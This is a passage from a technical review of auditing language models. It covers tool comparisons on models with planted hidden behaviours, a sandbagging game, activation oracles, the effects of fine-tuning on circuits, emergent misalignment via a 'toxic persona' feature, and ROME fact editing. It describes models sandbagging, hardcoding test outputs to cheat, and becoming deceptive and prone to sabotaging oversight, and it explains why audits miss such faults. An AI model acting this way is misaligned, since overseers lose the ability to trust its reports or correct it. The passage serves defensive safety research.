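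- *Three scaffolded tools:* versions of prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion in which another model writes a varied batch of inputs and the auditor receives all the results.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judged that at least one guess matched it. The full comparison took 11,648 runs, 16 for each combination of model and configuration.

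| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The best tool therefore needed no access to the model's internals, but it had to run the model outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services do not allow.

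Success rates varied widely around these averages. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and been through SFT, and in 82.6% when the second step was KTO instead. Its overall rate was 58.0% and each of the four groups contains 14 models, so its rate on the models that had learned from demonstrations works out to only about 31%. The tool has a model continue a document, so it suits models that learned their behaviour from documents.

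The benefit of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with SFT, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On demonstration-trained models with SFT, white-box tools made almost no difference. On models with KTO, they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Models trained with both demonstrations and KTO were the hardest to audit. Their average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

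Some individual results were much better. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used this model and 11 others while developing their tools, so the white-box results on it may be better than they would be on a new model. No white-box tool helped with the model that was kind to Anthropic's staff. Scaffolded user persona sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with SFT. In this method the model writes the user's lines, and it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

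### When evidence does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues expected the agent to reach better verdicts when a tool produced good evidence, but it often didn't. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because agents don't use the tools they have. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the target's reply, it often used words the target would probably have started with anyway. A scaffold fixes this by automatically generating many varied inputs, which explains why the same basic techniques went from no benefit to a gain of 16 points or more.

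A tool can also distract the agent from an approach that was working. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation. With Petri, the agent recognised a model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

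Even relevant evidence does not always lead an auditing agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. An SAE revealed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. The same feature would have been very useful to an auditor who already suspected cheating.

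The sandbagging game suggests that people have this problem too, because the blue team had correct probe results on Cedar but set them aside. A tool's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

### Asking a model about activations

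An activation oracle tries to make white-box evidence easier to use by putting it into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and train it to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the original model on a prompt, records an activation v, and writes the oracle a question containing a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at the placeholder becomes

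h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The fraction scales v to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as the existing activation. The oracle then generates an answer in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the activations. None of the examples came from a model with a planted secret, but the oracles still worked on such models to some extent. When a model had been trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a test where models had to conceal an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

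Later results were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but made-up answers when asked for more detail. Text inversion could instead explain many apparent successes. An activation carries information about nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. For example, an oracle that reports that Model B is reading an exam question may only have recovered words the auditor can already see in the prompt.

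Text inversion cannot explain all of the oracles' correct answers, because some of the information must have come from what the models had learned. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about invented people, such as someone's favourite food, and then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

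In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to correct these faults with better training questions, activations from several layers and a stronger signal. On their benchmark, where 0 means no better than chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They describe the gain in ability as marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

They also found that some poor results came from how researchers read the answers. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83.

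Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle each open question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed, they got an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. An auditor could use this method to get reliable leads, but could not treat the lack of an accepted answer as evidence that a model has no secret.

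A correct answer from the oracle, like a successful probe, shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle does not explain the mechanism, so an auditor who wants an explanation would still have to intervene on the model.

### How the planting changes the search

The differences within AuditBench raise the possibility that these games partly measure how the red team trained its models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* by checking what else had changed in models with planted faults. They compared each model with its original on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural its reasoning and activations looked.

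Some released models had deteriorated badly. One set, trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car, had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of these models to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. An audit that fails for this reason is weak evidence about how audits of a working assistant would go, because a working assistant would at least give an explanation to examine.

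Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. This restored much of what SFT had damaged. The logit lens tended to become more useful for recovering the rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

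For their own experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients. They found that they could repair much of the side damage by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ holds the original weights and W₁ the weights after training. In one model with an age bias, q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered towards the original. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to count as biased.

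An AI agent then audited 163 such models, starting from ten cases in which the model had given a biased answer, which is help a real auditor would rarely have. The agent was most successful with racial bias and least with age bias. Without white-box tools, it did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

No simple rule predicted which models were easier to audit. Models with a racial bias showed more of it in their activations if they had better medical accuracy, but models with a gender bias showed less of it if they were better at conversation. Wang and colleagues stress that all these links are correlations, so they don't establish that repairing a model would make its fault easier or harder to find. Still, a detection rate measured on damaged models could be too high or too low.

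### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, an assumed figure since nobody knows the true one. Write p for this prior probability, d for the chance that an audit detects a fault when there is one, and f for the chance that it accuses a sound model. The probability that a model has a fault after a clean audit is then

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

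If 100 out of 1,000 models have a fault, an audit with AuditBench's chat-only detection rate of 35.5% would miss 64.5 of them on average. If the audit never raises a false alarm (f = 0), it would also clear all 900 sound models, so 6.7% of the cleared models would have a fault.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from in AuditBench | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average of all tools on the hardest models | 8.0% |
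| 35.5% | Chat only, all models | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest models | 1.5% |

A clean audit with the best overall tool would therefore cut the risk by a little more than half. Reducing the risk to 1% would require an audit that detects about 91% of faults.

Assuming no false alarms is generous. If an audit detected 58% of faults but also flagged 20% of sound models, 5.5% of the models it cleared would have a fault. It would raise 238 alarms per 1,000 models, 180 of them false. If an audit flags sound models at a higher rate than faulty ones, a model that passes is more likely to have a fault than an unaudited one. The blue team in the sandbagging game flagged sound models at a higher rate in both phases, although five models are far too few to establish a rate.

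AuditBench cannot provide a value for f, because all its models have a planted fault. Its agent must also always make ten guesses, so it would name ten faults even in a sound model. The calculation therefore describes a hypothetical auditor who has the agent's success rate but can also recognise the right guess and discard the others, which is hard without knowing the answer.

Repeating the audit would help only if its misses were largely due to chance. If each audit independently had a 58% chance of finding any given fault, two clean audits would reduce the risk to 1.9%. But the chat-only agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and rarely found some others. In the extreme case, where an audit always finds half of all faults and never finds the rest, the risk is 5.3% after one clean audit, and repeating the audit does not lower it further. Combining tools that miss different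 faults, as chat and Petri do, should help more than running the same tool again.

Nobody knows how often audits detect faults that arise by accident in real models. Whoever planted a fault can tell whether an audit missed it, but a miss in a real model is counted only if someone later finds the fault by other means. The sandbagging game is also too small to estimate a detection rate even for sandbagging. In the second phase, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate from about 1% to 99%.

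Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without reasoning about it, while one that decides for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning or adapt to resist the auditor. Success rates in AuditBench vary several-fold with the training method, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces faults like those of a frontier model. Developers who audit their own released models face the same uncertainty, since a clean result could mean either that the model is sound or that the audit missed something.

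## What fine-tuning does to mechanisms

Developers usually keep training a model after an audit. They fine-tune it to follow a new policy or write better code, and customers may fine-tune it on their own documents. Each round changes the audited weights, so the auditor needs to know which findings still hold.

In the earlier example, one attention head added 3 units to the score for refusing a dangerous request and the rest of the network subtracted 1, so the model refused with a score of 2. Suppose a company then fine-tunes the model on customer-service chats. The head still detects danger and still adds 3 units, but the rest of the network now subtracts 4. The score is now −1, so the model complies, even though everything the auditor reported about the head is still true.

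### Comparing a model before and after

Researchers study the effects of fine-tuning by analysing the original and fine-tuned models with the same prompts and settings. They can search each model for the circuit that produces a behaviour and measure how much the two circuits overlap. They can also test whether the original circuit's components still produce the behaviour in the fine-tuned model, or copy activations from one model into the other to see which components make the models behave differently.

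Overlap is the easiest of these to misread, because even repeated searches of an unchanged model return different circuits. If J₀₀ is the average overlap between repeated searches of the original model, and J₀₁ the average overlap between searches of the original and searches of the fine-tuned model, the evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit is

J₀₀ − J₀₁,

and not 1 − J₀₁. The auditor should repeat the search on the new model as well, since fine-tuning may make the search itself more or less consistent.

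Large circuits have the opposite problem, because they overlap by chance. If two circuits each contain a random half of a model's heads, each will include about half of the other's heads.

Even a real change may have little to do with what the model learned, since any training changes the weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests comparing a harmful training run with matched benign controls. An auditor could fine-tune a second copy of the model on harmless data for the same number of steps, and discount any change that appears in both copies.

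### A thin layer over old abilities

The first careful experiments suggested that fine-tuning changes very little. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small transformers whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, they trained a model on several tasks, including counting how often the letter "a" appears in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. They planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving each string exactly one more "b" than "a".

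A model could therefore get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. A fine-tuned model that uses this shortcut computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is the small addition, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Models that had seen very few examples of counting "b" during pretraining learned the wrapper, and they failed when the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Models that had seen more of these examples mostly avoided the wrapper, unless the shortcut worked in every fine-tuning example.

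The wrapper was small enough that, after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old counting and damaged the new task. A probe could also still read the count of "a" from the activations. Removing the neurons gives stronger evidence than the probe that the old computation was intact, because it is a causal test.

A second test retrained the model on its old task. The model recovered the task within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included counting "b", and in about 3,000 steps if it had not. A model that had never learned to count "a" needed about 4,500 steps, even with a higher learning rate.

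Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. In two of the six fine-tuned versions, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists. After 30 steps of retraining, those two versions wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the model learning them for the first time. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from very few stories, but the result agrees with the counting experiments.

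If safety training works this way, a model's refusals are a wrapper over an intact ability to help with dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could then remove the wrapper by accident while fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task. This is a particular problem for safety audits. An audit of what a model can do might stay accurate through several rounds of fine-tuning, but an audit of its refusals covers the part most likely to change.

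The result depends on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues used rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, which is common in practice. At the higher of the two rates, some models did change how they computed the answer.

### A circuit that became stronger

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary language models. They studied entity tracking, in which the model reads that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on for seven boxes, and then completes "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of it. One of these, Goat-7B, was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added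 to them.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%, so the high faithfulness is not due to chance. This test also avoids the problem with overlap, because it measures whether the old heads still work without relying on a second search to find them.

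The heads also kept their roles. Some find the correct object's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a final group retrieves the object there. Prakash and colleagues confirmed this by copying the position signal between prompts. When the signal came from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model named the third object in the new prompt, whatever that object was. They then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the final group alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had not changed how those heads represent the answer.

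However, the original circuit accounts for less of the improvement from fine-tuning. In Goat-7B, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and the 72 heads alone account for 7 of them. In FLoat-7B, they account for 6. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original ones. Some of this growth may come from their search method, which has no clear rule for when to stop adding heads. But an auditor who concluded from a faithfulness of 0.88 that little had changed would have missed more than half of the improvement.

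Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. They inferred that fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce dangerous behaviour if developers build the base model responsibly, but cautioned that they had studied only one task. Their argument assumes that a responsibly built base model contains nothing dangerous for fine-tuning to enhance, and later work on harmful fine-tuning makes that doubtful.

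### Tasks the model could not do before

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that earlier studies had found small changes partly because they chose tasks that the models could already do fairly well. Their own study used mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly at. Before fine-tuning, the model continued number sequences correctly only 15.7% of the time and found least common multiples 18.8% of the time. Fine-tuning could raise both figures above 90%.

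They saved the model at intervals during fine-tuning and used EAP-IG, the fast search method described earlier, to find a circuit at each checkpoint. For n transitions between checkpoints, the rate of change was

Δ = (1/n) Σ (number changed from one checkpoint to the next) / (number in the first circuit).

They calculated this separately for nodes (the model's components) and the edges between them. Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was the same with other fine-tuning methods and in two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, though the largest model changed most.

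This result complicates the earlier finding because a model could keep nearly all the same heads but connect them differently. An auditor who only listed the heads in a circuit would report that the circuit had survived. Prakash and colleagues mainly compared heads, so their result and this one could both be true of the same model.

Part of the difference between nodes and edges comes from the measure itself, though. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head could lose nine of its ten edges in the circuit and still count as unchanged. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if the search added and dropped edges at random.

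EAP-IG also gives different results between runs on an unchanged model, and the formula counts an edge every time it enters or leaves the circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues checked stability by altering 10–90% of the prompts and measuring how much the circuit changed. Circuits in the trained models were more stable than those in a randomly initialised one. This check is close to the baseline an auditor needs, but they used it to show that the circuits were not arbitrary, and did not subtract the variation it measured from the changes they attributed to fine-tuning.

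Two other results suggest that at least some of the rewiring was real. First, the number of changes fell steadily as the model's accuracy levelled off, which constant noise in the search would not explain. Second, Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again, giving extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and it did better than when they chose five layers at random. Accuracy was 92.2% rather than 81.7% on number sequences, and 82.7% rather than 77.5% on addition and subtraction up to 300. The paper lists special learning rates for the most-changed layers but none for the random ones, so learning-rate tuning may explain part of the gain.

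Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning tends to strengthen a mechanism when the model can already do the task, and to reconnect components when it can't. This rule is tentative because the studies used different models, tasks and search methods. It also leaves open whether an old circuit stops working when its edges change. To find out, researchers would have to test the original edges in the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did with heads.

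### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several studies have found that RL damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Retaining by Doing* reports this for Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared the two methods on the same maths problems and concluded that RL amplifies existing capabilities while supervised fine-tuning replaces them.

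Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether RL also preserves more of a model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to answer science questions. To find a circuit, they paired each prompt with an altered one, for example with a different molecule, and gave every attention head h a mask value m_h between 0 and 1. The head's activation then became

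(1 − m_h) × (activation on the original prompt) + m_h × (activation on the altered prompt).

A training procedure adjusted the masks to make the answer to the altered prompt as likely as possible while changing few heads. A mask near 1 therefore means that the head carries information that determines the answer. After finding masks for each model, the researchers defined a head as vulnerable if

m_h(supervised) < m_h(RL) − δ,

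where δ is a minimum difference. They intended this to pick out heads that supervised fine-tuning degrades more than RL does. But the original model does not appear in the formula. A head that supervised fine-tuning left alone and RL strengthened would also count as vulnerable, although nothing had damaged it.

The main result is how many heads from the original circuit remained. The last column below gives the share that a random selection of the same number of the model's 576 heads would contain.

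| Model | Heads in its circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

Because the original circuit contains more than half of the model's heads, a large overlap was almost guaranteed. The supervised model kept 6 percentage points more of the original heads than chance would give, while the RL model kept 17 more. In the training runs with the highest scores on the new task, the supervised model kept 59.0% of the original heads and the RL model kept 72.5%. RL did better both times, but the study reports no repeated searches of the unchanged model, so it is unclear how much of either loss came from training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also suggest that RL can restore lost parts of a circuit, because the RL model's figure rose from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first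 and second pass through the data. The difference is about eight heads, which could easily be noise.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper describes the RL model as a copy of the supervised model that was trained further, so the study compares supervised fine-tuning with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The study also examined circuits for answering science questions, which was the new task, so the heads that RL preserved may not be the ones that support the abilities a model tends to forget.

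Two of the findings would still matter to an auditor if they held up. First, how much the original model relied on a head was only weakly correlated with how much either kind of training changed it (−0.125 and 0.022), so an auditor cannot assume that fine-tuning will spare the important heads or mainly affect them. Second, the RL model kept more of the circuit than the supervised model did, yet its output probabilities moved further from the original's. If that holds, a small change in outputs is weak evidence of a small change inside the model.

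The second finding seems to conflict with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that the shift in a model's output probabilities determines how much it forgets. Both findings could be right, because *RL's Razor* measured that shift on prompts from the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on prompts that tested old abilities.

### Looking for whatever has changed

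Circuit comparisons start from a behaviour the researcher has chosen, but a developer who has just fine-tuned a model may not know which behaviour to look at. In model diffing, researchers first find what differs between the internals of two related models, then interpret those differences.

The simplest way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning is to apply one sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both versions. For each feature, the researcher subtracts its average activation in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned model, then examines the features that changed most. This works only if the SAE's features still describe the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning creates a feature the SAE hasn't learned, the comparison will miss it.

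A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both models together. It encodes their activations, h_A and h_B, into a single sparse list z and rebuilds each with its own decoder:

h_A ≈ D_A z

h_B ≈ D_B z.

If a feature's direction has normal length in D_A but almost zero length in D_B, only model A uses that feature. The two models can have different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Qwen model of the same size. It translated a steering direction from one model through the shared features and found that the direction transferred to the other model. A developer could use this method to compare a model with a successor trained from scratch.

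Crosscoders are less reliable at detecting the small changes that an auditor is most likely to overlook. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoder training methods are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, and proposes a method designed to detect them.

Diffing can also reveal which features fine-tuning has suppressed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that training a model on written reasoning reused some of its existing features and suppressed others that only the original model used. The model did not learn to reason when the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features, but it still learned when they blocked changes to the original-only features. The suppression was therefore an unnecessary side effect, and an auditor would want to know whether any of the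 suppressed features had supported safe behaviour.

### Persona features

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of model diffing explaining a safety failure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

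Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 incorrect answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and every set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers about the same subjects did not have this effect. Many before-and-after studies lack a matched control of this kind.

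They then compared the models with an SAE that had 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original model towards each feature to see whether it became misaligned, and the misaligned models away from it to see whether they recovered. They limited the strength of the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
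4. They interpreted the ten features with the strongest effects by reading the texts on which those features were most active.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Several others concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Among the models they examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

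Fine-tuning a model on bad answers can make it misaligned in general. One proposed explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. The fine-tuning makes a malicious or sarcastic character more active, because such a character would plausibly give those answers, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later supported this by finding similar features in four other models, all open-weight. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back to near their normal rate of such answers. The harmful training also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, which a method that ranks features only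 by how much they increased would miss.

Researchers who search a misaligned model for differences may find a description of its misbehaviour and mistake it for the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by identifying the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then testing whether they affect the misalignment that develops later. Because features overlap in superposition, changing almost any large enough set of directions could disturb the model's behaviour. The study therefore also tests random sets of directions of the same size.

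These results undermine the hope that a responsibly built base model makes later fine-tuning safe. As Prakash and colleagues would predict, fine-tuning enhanced an ability the model already had, but it was the ability to play a villain. Any model trained on a broad range of human writing probably has that ability.

### How little training it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already much more active when 5% of the examples (300) were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the researchers' tests.

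They see this as a possible early warning. It could also be a false alarm, since a developer who trained on the 5% mixture and then stopped would have a model that passes the tests. Another of their findings supports the early-warning interpretation. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

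Further training reversed the misalignment just as easily. The researchers fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on secure code instead, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training instead on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%.

These figures measure only the model's outputs, so they do not establish that the persona feature had returned to its original level or that the mechanism was the same as before. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was more likely to go on writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the unrelated health data had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. Given Jain and colleagues' experiments, a brief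 correction could be another wrapper.

The researchers call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could measure it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 revealing prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick them out from the other 96, and the researchers did not test whether steering could identify the important features without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

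### Which changes call for a new audit

The amount of training doesn't reliably predict how much a model's behaviour will change. In the counting experiments, fewer than 20 neurons separated the new behaviour from the old one, and in GPT-4o about 140 examples were enough to reverse a broad change in behaviour. The training method isn't a reliable predictor either. RL may preserve more of a model's circuits, but a reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when the OpenAI researchers used RL to reward it for bad advice.

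Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model less safe. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on benign text written by people. Auditors should therefore do at least a brief check after any change to the weights, by running the old tests on the new model. They should measure whether the old circuit is still faithful, whether ablating it still removes the behaviour, and whether known features such as the toxic persona have moved further than they do in a benign control run. This takes much less work than a new search. Prakash and colleagues needed only 500 prompts to measure how well their circuit worked in each model.

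A different result on any of those tests warrants a full audit. For example, if ablating the old refusal circuit no longer stops the refusals, the model has probably developed a second way to refuse that nobody has examined. If the circuit works as before but the model now complies with dangerous requests, something outside the circuit is overriding it, as in the customer-service example. Low overlap between the old and new circuits does not by itself warrant a full audit.

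Some changes justify a full audit even if the model still passes the old tests. One is a new ability, because the model may have reconnected its components in ways that tests of the old circuit would not detect. Another is training on unchecked data, or with a reward that the model could earn by cheating, since these conditions produced broad misalignment in GPT-4o and deception in the coding model. A third is training aimed at the audited behaviour. If the audit covered refusal, for example, a developer who fine-tunes the model to refuse fewer harmless requests is deliberately changing the mechanism the audit described.

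Claims of absence, such as a report that a model has no hidden objective, need a stricter rule. They should lapse whenever the weights change, including when a developer retrains the model to correct a fault that the audit found. An auditor who reported that a model's refusals depend on a certain attention head can test that head again, but a claim of absence covers all of the old weights, and no short list of tests can extend it to new ones.

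## What happens when a located mechanism is edited

Fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms as a by-product of training on examples. A developer who knows which components produce an unwanted behaviour could instead change their weights directly. For instance, if an audit traced Model B's refusals to a head that responds to exam wording, the developer might rewrite only that head. Such a mechanism edit may not change the behaviour as intended, and it may damage something else.

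Most of the evidence comes from editing single facts. Developers also try to remove whole subjects, such as how to make weapons, but the immediate effects of an edit are easiest to see with a single fact. Researchers can state the fact in a few words, choose a false replacement and check what the model now answers.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first had to find out where the model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. For this they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs:

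1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher records all its activations.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the encoded words "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one activation from the first run, then measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring only the MLP layers' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention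 heads in later layers carry that information to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear step, turns the residual stream into a list of activations k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values, where k is the key that identifies the subject and Wk is the value retrieved for it. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME has to edit W so that the Space Needle's key retrieves a different value.

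It finds the key k* by averaging the activations at the end of "The Space Needle" over 50 short, random introductions. It finds the new value v* by searching for an output that would make the model answer "Paris" but hardly change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which directions the layer's keys usually take. The edit causes less total squared error in the values of ordinary keys than any other change that makes k* retrieve exactly v*. It is rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so it leaves that output unchanged only if k is at right angles to C⁻¹k*.

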